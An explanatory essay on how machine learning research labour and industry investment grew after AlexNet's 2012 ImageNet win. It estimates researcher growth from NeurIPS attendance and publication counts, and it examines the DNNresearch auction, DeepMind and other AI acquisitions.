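# The growth of machine learning research labour and industry investment after 2012

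## What happened in machine learning in 2012, and what counts as research input?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the autumn of 2012, a program by three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. It was a neural network, a kind of model that most specialists in image recognition had set aside. Over the following years, the number of people doing machine learning research and the amount companies spent on it both rose quickly.

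A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. An image recogniser takes the colour values of the pixels as input and produces a score for each possible label. Training sets the weights. The computer compares the network's output for an example with the correct answer, then works backwards from the last layer to the first, changing each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers had this procedure, called backpropagation, by the 1980s.

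Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and large amounts of training data. *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) defines it as the use of multiple layers to represent data at several levels of abstraction. In a network for photographs, units in the first layer respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The network learns these patterns during training, without a programmer specifying them.

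### The ImageNet challenge and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, began in 2006, aiming to cover every noun in English. Her group collected the pictures from the internet and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They organised a yearly contest that used part of the collection from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, then used them to label about 150,000 others.

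The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. The organisers allowed five guesses because each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several objects. If a photograph of a strawberry next to an apple was labelled "strawberry", a program could name the apple as well without being penalised.

Russakovsky and colleagues list the entrants for the first five years:

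| Year | Winner of the classification task | Top-5 error | Teams, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America, with two universities | 28.2% | 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 4 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% | 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 24 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% | 36 |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 trained a fairly simple classifier on features that people had designed, such as statistics of local gradients and textures. AlexNet, named after its main programmer, Alex Krizhevsky, learned its features from the raw pixels. It cut the best earlier error by 9.4 percentage points, about four times the gain of the year before. The organisers changed some of the 1,000 classes between years, so it is safer to compare AlexNet with the 2012 runner-up, which was tested on the same photographs. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo entry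 with hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so the older approach had stopped improving, at least on this task.

Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3% rather than 16.4%. Both figures are correct, and ImageNet's official 2012 results page lists them side by side. The 16.4% entry used only the training photographs that every team received, so it is the fairer figure for comparing methods. The 15.3% entry also used extra photographs from the wider collection. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) gives 15.3% in its abstract, which is probably why that figure spread. The paper also breaks the result into steps. A single network had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%, and adding two more networks, first trained on a release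 of about 15 million images, reduced it to 15.3%. Most of the advance came from the design of the single network, but some came from more computation and some from more data.

Error rates in the contest kept falling after 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for the 2015 winner, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and 2.25% for 2017, when the classification contest ended.

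*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum in California, describes how three people divided the work on the entry. Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student, believed that neural networks would improve with more data and saw ImageNet as a chance to show it. He persuaded Krizhevsky, a fellow student who was good at making code run fast on graphics cards, to join him. These chips were made for 3D games but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, their supervisor, led the project. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two graphics cards, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it. In 2013, Google bought the company the three had formed.

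Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet. In their prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The ImageNet competition's entry lists support their account of neglect, although winners have some reason to remember it as worse than it was. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) lists no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011 and only AlexNet in 2012, although neural networks had already won some smaller contests.

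Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the world had about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students. This is one insider's guess, and it depends on a strict definition of an expert. More people could probably train a deep network, since most entries in the 2013 contest already relied on them. But he made the guess more than a year after AlexNet, and the community is very unlikely to have been larger in 2012.

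The wider field did not expect the change either. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) write in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that mainstream machine learning researchers widely regarded deep networks as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. This matters for tracing causes, because people who did not expect the result cannot have moved into the field in anticipation of it.

### What goes into research

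The three people behind the 2012 breakthrough relied on Li's photographs and the paid labour that went into them, on chips and programming tools that Nvidia had developed for other purposes, and on decades of earlier work on neural networks. In the epilogue to the 2017 reprint, they call the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Anyone measuring how much effort goes into progress has to decide which of these things to count.

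Research labour means the people doing machine learning research, which an analyst can measure by headcount or working time. Research input means everything used to produce new methods: research labour, experiment compute, and data. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. It excludes the computing power that serves finished products, such as an app that sorts customers' photographs with an already trained network.

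Krizhevsky's year of adjustments illustrates why experiment compute matters. One full training run took five to six days on his two graphics cards. Such a machine can complete at most about 60 to 70 full runs a year, however many ideas its owner has. A second researcher sharing the machine would have added ideas, but more runs would have required a second machine. It is difficult to determine how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other, and the answer affects every later estimate of what additional researchers contributed.

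The most common measure of research output is algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 100 units of computing to reach a given error and a new one needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. In the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained two versions of a small four-layer network on a standard set of images. One used the traditional function inside each unit, and the other used a simpler function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The version with the simpler function reached 25% error on its training images in about a sixth as many steps. If each step takes about the same computing power in both versions, this one-line change made training about six times as efficient.

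Other improvements fit the measure less well. AlexNet also used dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly, doing well on the photographs it had trained on and worse on new ones. If the target error is low enough, dropout may be the more efficient method, because the network never reaches that target without it. Whether an idea counts as progress can therefore depend on the target error.

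The falling error in the contest reflects both better methods and more computing power, so it does not measure algorithmic efficiency either. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the chips on graphics cards).

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research input that produced it. Suppose 100 researchers double algorithmic efficiency every year, and some years later 400 researchers, with four times the experiment compute and data, also double it every year. Progress is as fast as before, but research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. This can happen even if the later researchers are just as able, because they may be duplicating one another's work or the easy improvements may be gone.

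Much of the evidence on the field's growth concerns spending or headcount, and neither reliably indicates how much research gets done. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has ten researchers who earn $200,000 each and do only research. A few years later it has 20 researchers who earn $500,000 each and spend a quarter of their time on the company's products. The wage bill has risen fivefold, from $2 million to $10 million, and headcount has doubled, but research labour has risen by only half, from ten person-years a year to 15. If some of that labour goes into ideas that a colleague is already testing, the number of new methods will have grown by even less.

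Spending and the number of researchers could diverge just as much in practice, as Bengio's choices in early 2014 show. He told MIT Technology Review that he did not think earning ten times more would make him happier, and he stayed at his university. Had he taken a job at ten times the pay, spending on his work would have risen tenfold without adding a researcher. Instead, he planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year, which would add 11 people to research for the cost of their stipends.

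### Two causal questions

To what extent did deep learning's early success attract people and money to machine learning after 2012, and how much of the later progress came from having more of both?

Between 2012 and 2014, the number of teams in the contest rose from six to 36, while the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. Part of the rise in teams reflects a new task, finding every object in a picture, which the organisers added in 2013. But even without the six teams that entered only that task, 18 teams competed in classification in 2013, up from six the year before. More teams may have brought more ideas that lowered the error, or the lower error may have attracted more teams. Faster chips could also have done both, by improving everyone's results and making it cheaper to enter. The figures in the contest table would look much the same in each case, so it is hard to tell from them which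 explanation is right.

Estimating what the additional researchers achieved requires an explanation of why they joined the field. If the number of researchers rises tenfold while the rate of progress doubles, the newcomers may have caused the doubling. But the figures would be identical if cheaper computing had doubled the rate of progress by itself and the better results had then drawn people in, in which case the newcomers would have contributed nothing. Progress would then have raised research input, which is the reverse of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Ignoring this reverse causation will usually make additional researchers look more productive than they were.

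The success visible in 2014 was partly the product of hiring that followed the success of 2012. Anyone who joined the field in late 2014 had seen GoogLeNet as well as AlexNet, and GoogLeNet was the work of eight people at Google. Two of them, Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, appear in the 2013 entry lists under Berkeley and New York University. Their moves increased Google's headcount but not the number of researchers worldwide. To say how many people AlexNet attracted to the field, one has to know how much of the later success would have happened without those who had already joined.

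Dotan and Milli argue that the rise of a type of model is self-reinforcing, which complicates the measurement of progress. Once many researchers had committed themselves to deep learning, companies such as Google and Facebook built software that made deep networks much easier to create, and chip makers designed hardware for them. The field also came to judge methods mainly in settings with plenty of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. On Dotan and Milli's account, the newcomers helped choose the measure of progress as well as improve results on it. A method that did well with 1,000 examples and one ordinary processor could improve a great deal after 2012 and barely affect the results that most people watched.

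## How fast did the number of machine learning researchers grow?

Nobody keeps a register of machine learning researchers, so every estimate of their number relies on something easier to count, such as conference tickets or names on papers. Estimates of yearly growth after 2012 range from 9% to 89%, mostly because the counts include different things. Adjusting for these differences leaves a much narrower range.

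### Attendance at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the largest yearly meeting in machine learning. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published the AlexNet paper there in December 2012. The attendance figures below come from the conference's fact sheets (NeurIPS 2024, 2025).

| Year | Attendance | Change on the year before | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,354 | | In person |
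| 2011 | 1,452 | +7% | In person |
| 2012 | 1,676 | +15% | In person |
| 2013 | 1,994 | +19% | In person |
| 2014 | 2,581 | +29% | In person |
| 2015 | 3,852 | +49% | In person |
| 2016 | 5,231 | +36% | In person |
| 2017 | 8,008 | +53% | In person |
| 2018 | 8,648 | +8% | In person |
| 2019 | 13,000 | +50% | In person |
| 2020 | 22,823 | +76% | Online |
| 2021 | 17,091 | −25% | Online |
| 2022 | 15,390 | −10% | 9,835 in person, the rest online |
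| 2023 | 16,382 | +6% | 13,307 in person, the rest online |
| 2024 | 19,756 | +21% | 16,777 in person, the rest online |
| 2025 | about 26,382 | +34% | About 25,000 in person, the rest online |

The compound rate is the constant yearly growth that would turn the first figure into the last, and is useful for comparing periods of different lengths. Attendance in 2019 was 7.76 times that of 2012. The seventh root of 7.76 is 1.34, so attendance grew 34% a year. The same calculation gives 11% a year for 2010 to 2012 and 12 to 13% for 2019 to 2025.

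The number of registrants grew by 12.5% a year from 2019 to 2025 if the 2025 sheet's stated total is used, or by 13.2% if the sum of its parts is used. The sheet gives a total of about 26,382, but its parts (about 24,500 in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online) sum to 27,329. If the organisers rounded the San Diego figure to the nearest 500, that would explain only about a quarter of the difference.

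The online years distort the series much more. Attendance rose by 76% in 2020 and fell by a quarter in 2021, but the number of machine learning researchers cannot have changed that much. An online conference requires no flight or hotel, so people with a passing interest can register, and many of them did not return the next year. In-person attendance was lower in 2022 than in 2019, then grew by about 36% a year to 2025, faster than during the boom of the 2010s. Some of that growth came from people resuming travel after the pandemic. Measuring in-person attendance from 2019 to 2025 avoids this problem and gives growth of about 11% a year.

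Ticket limits push the attendance figures down. According to the 2024 sheet, a ticket lottery kept in-person registration from rising even more. The 8% rise in 2018, between two years of about 50%, seems to reflect a full venue more than a pause in interest. When tickets run out, attendance depends on the venue's capacity, so a move to a larger venue can look like growth in the field. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place for each accepted paper in the core tracks, and other authors had to register with the general public. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter that the conference will run from 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, so there is no attendance figure yet.

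Attendance also includes people who do no research. Companies send recruiters and exhibitors, and the 2024 programme had 58 exhibitor events and a new track for high school students, which drew 330 projects. Neither fact sheet gives the share of attendees who were researchers. If it fell from 90% in 2012 to 60% in 2019, the number of researchers attending would have risen from about 1,500 to 7,800, or 26% a year, compared with 34% for total attendance. These shares are invented, but they show that even a large influx of recruiters would account for only part of the growth.

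Students are harder to classify. A doctoral student who spends the whole year on experiments often supplies more research labour than a professor with teaching duties, while a student who comes to look for a job and never publishes supplies very little.

### Other ways to count researchers

Counting attendance at more conferences reduces the influence of any one venue. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports 101,120 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025, 26% of them at NeurIPS.

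This total is a poor measure of growth, partly because the list of conferences keeps changing. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which draws on the previous edition of the same report, covers thirteen. The text of the 2026 edition names sixteen, and its charts add another, ACL, a conference on language processing. The total includes ACL's 6,330 attendees, since the individual figures do not reach 101,120 without them. Some of the difference between the latest total and one from an older edition therefore comes from added conferences rather than added people. Even with a fixed list, a researcher who attends three conferences is counted three times. ICCV, a computer vision conference with 7,730 attendees in 2025, takes place only in odd years, which raises the total in those years.

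Submission counts, unlike registration counts, exclude recruiters. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, compared with 17,491 in 2024, a rise of 23% if both figures cover every track of the conference. But the 2024 figure includes 1,820 papers in a separate track for datasets and tests, and it is unclear from the 2025 sheet whether its figure includes that track. If it covers only the main track, the rise was 38%. NeurIPS received about 13,300 submissions in 2023, an estimate based on the 2024 sheet, which reports that 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, went to ethics review that year. Submissions therefore rose by about 31% in 2024, while registrations rose by 21%.

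Submission counts don't directly measure the number of researchers, because one person can contribute to many papers and a paper can have many authors. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives, and researchers resubmit many of these to the next conference, so submissions can rise even if nobody joins the field.

The number of reviewers comes closer to a headcount of researchers. NeurIPS used about 15,500 in 2024 and 21,921 in 2025. The increase of roughly 40% is weak evidence of the field's growth, because the organisers recruit as many reviewers as the submissions require. But the 2025 figure does give a rough minimum for the size of the field, since the organisers judged these reviewers able to assess a machine learning paper.

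Counts of doctorates and official job statistics don't depend on which conferences are fashionable, but doctorate counts lag and job statistics are coarse. A student who chose deep learning because of AlexNet and started a doctorate in 2013 would typically have finished around 2018 or later, so doctorate counts understate the early growth. They also miss physicists and programmers who moved into the field without a new degree. US government employment statistics put all computing research scientists in one occupation, whether they work on neural networks or databases, and classify many people who do machine learning research at companies as software developers. Individual employment records are more precise, and economists have used them to track 42,000 researchers, but only in the United States.

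Publication databases cover the whole world. Stanford HAI used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific papers, to count about 102,000 AI papers in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of 9% a year. A program classifies papers as AI by comparing each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 topics. The count includes work on logic, multi-agent systems and evolutionary computation, some of which has little to do with machine learning.

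A count of authors also misses much of the work inside companies. Companies produced only 11.5% of the 2024 AI papers for which the database records an affiliation. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, although companies' share of notable new models kept growing. At least some of their research has evidently stopped appearing in papers, so the count will miss more of the field's labour as more of it moves into companies that keep results to themselves.

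### Why a narrow count grows faster than a broad one

The highest growth rate comes from counting the people who published on one new topic. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used OpenAlex to count how many people had published in four areas of software research. For computer vision, they counted only people with a paper tagged both "computer vision" and "deep learning".

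They do not state how fast the number of authors grew, but two of their other figures imply it. Their simplest estimate of the returns to research effort, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of authors. Computer vision needed half as much computing power every nine months for the same performance. As a continuous rate, that is ln 2 ÷ 0.75 = 0.924 a year. Their simple estimate of r is 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown at a continuous rate of 0.924 ÷ 1.45 = 0.637 a year. Since e^0.637 is about 1.89, that is 89% a year. The same steps give the rates for the other areas:

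| Area | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Simple estimate of r | Implied yearly growth in authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision with deep learning | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 58% |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 9% |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 8% |

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a reward for success. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints, as in planning a factory's output. Researchers had worked on SAT and linear programming for decades, and deep learning did not transform either the way it transformed computer vision.

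Growth of 89% a year for ten years multiplies the number of authors almost 600 times. As Erdil and colleagues point out, a narrow measure of a new field can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Suppose machine learning has 10,000 researchers, including 100 who work on deep learning, and ten years later it has 30,000, including 18,000 who work on deep learning. Within the same population, the broad count has tripled, or grown 12% a year, while the narrow count has risen 180-fold, or 68% a year.

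The yearly growth factor of the narrow count equals that of the broad count multiplied by that of the narrow field's share of the broad one. If the number of AI authors rose by 9% a year, as the number of AI papers did, the share working on deep learning for vision must have risen by about 74% a year (1.89 ÷ 1.09), so little of the 89% can be growth in AI research as a whole. Over ten years, the share would have grown roughly 250-fold. Since it can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 0.4%, and growth of this kind has to stop once most AI researchers have moved into deep learning for vision.

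Some of the rise in the share came from new people, and some from researchers who were already there. A specialist in hand-designed image features who switched to neural networks in 2014 increased the number of deep learning researchers but not the number of machine learning researchers. Another researcher may have continued the same statistical work but started calling it "learning" because the word had come to attract readers and grants. OpenAlex tags papers by their text, so both appear as new deep learning authors, just like someone who arrived from another field. Conference figures have the same problem, since an established statistician who first goes to NeurIPS in 2016 is counted as one more attendee.

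Low starting points also affect growth rates in other series. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, or by about 80% a year. GitHub was three years old in 2011. Only 206,880 of the 2025 projects had received ten or more "stars" from other users, and most of the rest were personal experiments.

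The broad count better measures how many people entered machine learning. For progress in image recognition alone, a narrow count usefully excludes people who worked on unrelated problems, but it also excludes those whose general improvements to training methods and software helped everyone. Erdil and colleagues write that their results depend on which count they use and that they have too little data to settle the choice. If their count of authors grew faster than the labour that produced the progress, they underestimate what each increase in research effort achieved.

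### Why paper counts have stopped measuring labour

All the publication measures assume that the number of papers a person writes in a year stays roughly stable. In the past two years this assumption has failed, most visibly on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains the decision on arXiv's behalf. Before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who submitted far more. With AI tools that limit is no longer clear, and submissions per author are rising sharply across open repositories. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

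By her figures, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth rose from about 10% a year over the first eight years to about 40% a year over the next two. Had the earlier rate continued, the server would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,700 fewer than it did. It is very unlikely that enough new scientists appeared in two years to write the extra papers. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, submissions in the server's AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years. If submissions were a measure of labour, the number of AI researchers would have more than doubled every year.

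People disagree about what the extra papers are worth. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) blames most of the growth on AI tools that make it easy to submit boilerplate papers in bulk. Avasthi replies, in effect, that science has sped up. He argues that a researcher with AI agents running analyses overnight can get from one result to the next in days instead of months, and that a cap based on moderators' time holds back real work. On either view, the same person now produces more papers, so a rise in papers no longer implies a similar rise in people.

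The cap will not restore the old relationship. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so telescoper expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns to submit. The number of submitters would then rise even if the number of researchers stayed the same. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still grew to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of the cap.

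Paper counts from the 2010s are a safer guide to the number of researchers, because the AI tools that let each researcher write more papers did not yet exist. Counts of distinct authors are more robust than paper counts, since someone who writes ten papers instead of two is still one author. But AI tools can raise author counts too, by helping people publish a first paper they would never have finished otherwise.

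### A range for growth in research labour

For 2012 to 2019, the 34% growth in NeurIPS attendance is probably too high for the field as a whole. Recruiters and exhibitors inflated it, as did established researchers from neighbouring areas who had begun to attend. The 9% growth in AI papers is almost certainly too low, because it averages machine learning with branches of AI that grew more slowly and misses unpublished company research.

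The topic labels in Stanford HAI's data allow a rough correction to the lower figure. About 196,000 of the 258,000 AI papers from 2024, or 76%, are labelled as machine learning. If the share in 2013 was between a third and a half, which is a guess, machine learning papers grew by 13 to 17% a year. The higher figure, NeurIPS's growth rate, falls to 26% with the hypothetical correction for recruiters, and would be near 30% if their influx was smaller.

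A defensible estimate is that the number of machine learning researchers grew by 15 to 30% a year from 2012 to 2019, or about three- to sixfold in total. For 2019 to 2025, the attendance figures support an estimate of roughly 10 to 15% a year. This estimate is less certain because the pandemic and the ticket lottery distort the figures, and paper counts can no longer be used as a check. Together, the two ranges imply that the field was five to 15 times as large in 2025 as in 2012. These are estimates of headcount, and research labour may have grown faster or slower as researchers moved into company jobs.

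Part of this growth would have happened without AlexNet. NeurIPS attendance rose by 7% in 2011 and 15% in 2012, and most of the 2012 increase must have been under way before the ImageNet result, which came only about two months before that year's conference. In two other areas of computing research, SAT solvers and linear programming, the number of authors grew by 8 to 9% a year over two decades, so growth of about 10% a year was probably normal for a healthy area of computer science. If NeurIPS attendance had kept growing at its 2010–2012 rate of 11% a year, about 3,500 people would have attended in 2019, compared with the 13,000 who did. At the 2011 rate of 7%, about 2,700 would have attended. However, two yearly changes are weak evidence of a trend, and the conference moved from Vancouver to Granada to Lake Tahoe in those years, which may have affected attendance as much as any change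 in the number of researchers.

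## What did companies buy and build?

During the December 2012 NeurIPS conference, where Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented AlexNet, four companies bid to hire the three of them. Over the next decade, companies bought dozens of small AI firms, founded laboratories, invested in start-ups and built data centres. People often count all of this as "AI investment", although only part of the money pays for research.

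### The DNNresearch auction

The three researchers incorporated DNNresearch in 2012. The company had no product and no other employees, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*. Hinton told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that they set it up solely for an acqui-hire, in which a buyer takes over a company mainly to employ its staff. Companies pay far more to acquire a business than to hire the same people, about ten times as much by Hinton's estimate in a 2025 conversation summarised in TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*.

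Hinton also had a personal reason to sell. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said he needed several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties. He had taught an online course hoping to earn it, but the course made no money.

Several large companies had asked to hire the three, fund them or buy their company. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered $12 million, according to Aibrary's summary of *Genius Makers* (2021), by the technology reporter Cade Metz. Hinton had no idea whether that was a good price. A Toronto colleague who was an expert on auctions advised him to hold one.

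Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a young London start-up, emailed their bids while Hinton and his students watched from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. In Metz's account, each bid had to be at least $1 million higher than the last, and the auction would end if an hour passed without a new one. The bids arrived in a Gmail account, and according to Readsome's summary of the book, *Genius Makers*, Microsoft worried that Google might be reading them. DeepMind dropped out early, and Microsoft left after the price reached $22 million. Google and Baidu then raised it to $44 million. Hinton suspended the bidding for the night, and the next day he told Baidu that the auction was over.

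Geoffrey Hinton told Mitchell that $44 million seemed as much money as anybody could want, so he and his two colleagues began to care more about whom they would work for. He had spent the summer of 2012 at Google with Jeff Dean, a senior engineer, and liked the group. He also could not fly at the time, which ruled out travelling to China.

The sale became public in March 2013. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google, while Hinton would divide his time between the company and the university. Google had also recently given Hinton's research group a separate gift of $600,000. The university did not mention a price, and Google declined to disclose one, according to AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013). A company that entered deep learning in 2013 because of the news could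 therefore not have been responding to the $44 million price, unless it had taken part in the auction.

### What $44 million measured

Hinton stopped the DNNresearch auction while Baidu was still bidding, so the $44 million Google paid may be less than a completed auction would have raised. An auction with rising bids normally ends near the most that the second-highest bidder will pay. If, for example, Google would have paid up to $100 million and Baidu up to $60 million, a completed auction would have raised about $60 million, and stopping early would have cost the sellers about $16 million. The actual price is therefore a minimum for what Google was willing to pay. If the two companies were still raising each other by about $1 million at a time, it is also close to a minimum for Baidu.

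Hinton's preference for Google makes the price harder to interpret. Google offered working conditions as well as money. Peter Norvig, then a director of research there, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Baidu might have had to pay much more than $44 million to persuade him to turn that down. These three people accepted that price from the buyer they liked best, so other researchers could not have counted on getting as much.

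The number of bidders also greatly affected how much Google paid. The final price was almost four times Baidu's first offer, although AlexNet had not changed. After Microsoft left, the two remaining bidders added half of the final price. If Baidu had not bid, Google might have paid about $22 million for the same people.

Some companies saw no value in this research. According to TeamDay's summary, Hinton said he offered Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry phone, better speech recognition for free, along with an intern to install it. The company replied that it was not interested in speech recognition. Google, by contrast, paid $44 million, less than a thousandth of its 2012 revenue of about $50 billion. A very small improvement to its search engine or advertising would have covered the price, even if the three researchers had never produced another important idea.

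Google also got technology it could use immediately. Hinton said in a 2025 interview that the acquisition included the image recognition network and some other technology. In May 2013, Google launched a photo search based on the Toronto network, which let people find their own pictures of flowers, for example, without having labelled them. Hinton has described the company as a vehicle for an acqui-hire, but part of the price may have been for this technology. If it was worth several million dollars to Google, Google paid that much less for the people.

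### Laboratories and acquisitions, 2013 to 2017

The table lists some of the main purchases and new laboratories of the next few years. Most of the prices come from press reports, because a large company usually does not have to disclose what it paid for a small one.

| Date | Company | Purchase or laboratory | Reported sum | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Baidu | Institute of Deep Learning | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
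| March 2013 | Google | DNNresearch | $44 million | 3 |
| December 2013 | Facebook | AI laboratory under Yann LeCun | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| January 2014 | Google | DeepMind | $400 million to $650 million | About 50 |
| May 2014 | Baidu | Silicon Valley laboratory under Andrew Ng | $300 million over five years | 200 planned |
| Early 2015 | Uber | Staff of a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre | Undisclosed | About 40 |
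| December 2015 | OpenAI | New non-profit laboratory | $1 billion pledged | 52 in 2016 |
| June 2016 | Twitter | Magic Pony | $150 million | 11 with doctorates, plus others |
| August 2016 | Intel | Nervana | More than $350 million | 48 |
| December 2016 | Uber | Geometric Intelligence | Undisclosed | 15 |
| May 2017 | Apple | Lattice Data | About $200 million | About 20 engineers |

Baidu built its own laboratory after losing the auction, though it must have begun planning before the sale became public. Kai Yu, who ran its new institute, had led the NEC team that won the first ImageNet challenge in 2010 with hand-designed features. In 2014, Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had also worked at Google, to oversee its research.

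Facebook formed a deep learning group in September 2013 and recruited LeCun to run it, though he kept a part-time post at New York University. His university colleague Rob Fergus also joined Facebook. That December, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared at the Lake Tahoe conference with uniformed guards. Alex Rubinsteyn, a bioinformatics researcher who attended, complained that Facebook had crossed a cultural boundary between universities and Silicon Valley. Norvig thought companies attracted researchers with their computing resources and the number of staff they could offer a research leader.

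Google's purchase of DeepMind was much larger than any of these moves. DeepMind had no product, but its researchers had recently published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen images alone and beat an expert human at three of them. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that about a dozen of DeepMind's 50 or so employees were deep learning experts, and that this was probably the main reason Google bought it. He estimated that there were about 50 such experts worldwide, so by his count Google acquired almost a quarter of them. Before the purchase, Norvig had said that Google employed more than 5% but less than 50% of the leading experts in machine learning.

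DeepMind had some 50 employees when Google bought it and about 400 by 2016. Google paid for nearly all of the hiring in between, so its spending on DeepMind's research includes the yearly budgets as well as the purchase price.

Amazon was competing for the same experts by January 2014, but it built more inside product teams. In 2015 it bought Orbeus, a start-up whose software recognised objects in photographs. By September 2017, more than 5,000 people at Amazon worked on Alexa, its voice assistant. That number covers product development as well as research, so it is not comparable with DeepMind's 400.

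In early 2015, Uber hired about 40 people from the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to develop self-driving cars. Six were leaders of research projects and the rest were mostly engineers. The centre had employed somewhat more than 100 people, so it lost over a third of its staff. Uber later gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and fellowships. A list of acquisitions would omit this move because Uber didn't buy anything, but it involved over ten times as many people as the sale of DNNresearch.

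OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sutskever as its research director. Its backers pledged $1 billion, far more than it spent on research that year. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the pledge in the first few years, and the non-profit eventually received about $130 million in donations. Epoch AI's database of AI companies lists 52 staff at OpenAI in 2016.

Most of the companies acquired later were start-ups with no more than a few dozen employees. Magic Pony's founders had developed neural networks that sharpen video. Nervana designed chips and software for training neural networks, and Lattice Data turned unstructured text and images into databases. In each case the buyer got a team and a product or design, and the reports rarely show how much of the price was for each.

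### The price per researcher

Newspapers often quote the purchase price per employee. This was about $14.7 million for DNNresearch ($44 million for 3 employees) and $8 million for DeepMind ($400 million, the lowest reported price, for 50 employees).

By these figures, a researcher at DNNresearch cost almost twice as much as an employee at DeepMind, though not all of DeepMind's employees were researchers. If Google wanted only the dozen deep learning experts, it paid $33 million for each. At the highest reported price, $650 million, it paid $13 million per employee or $54 million per expert. Estimates of the price per researcher at DeepMind therefore range from $8 million to $54 million, depending on which press report is right and who counts as a researcher.

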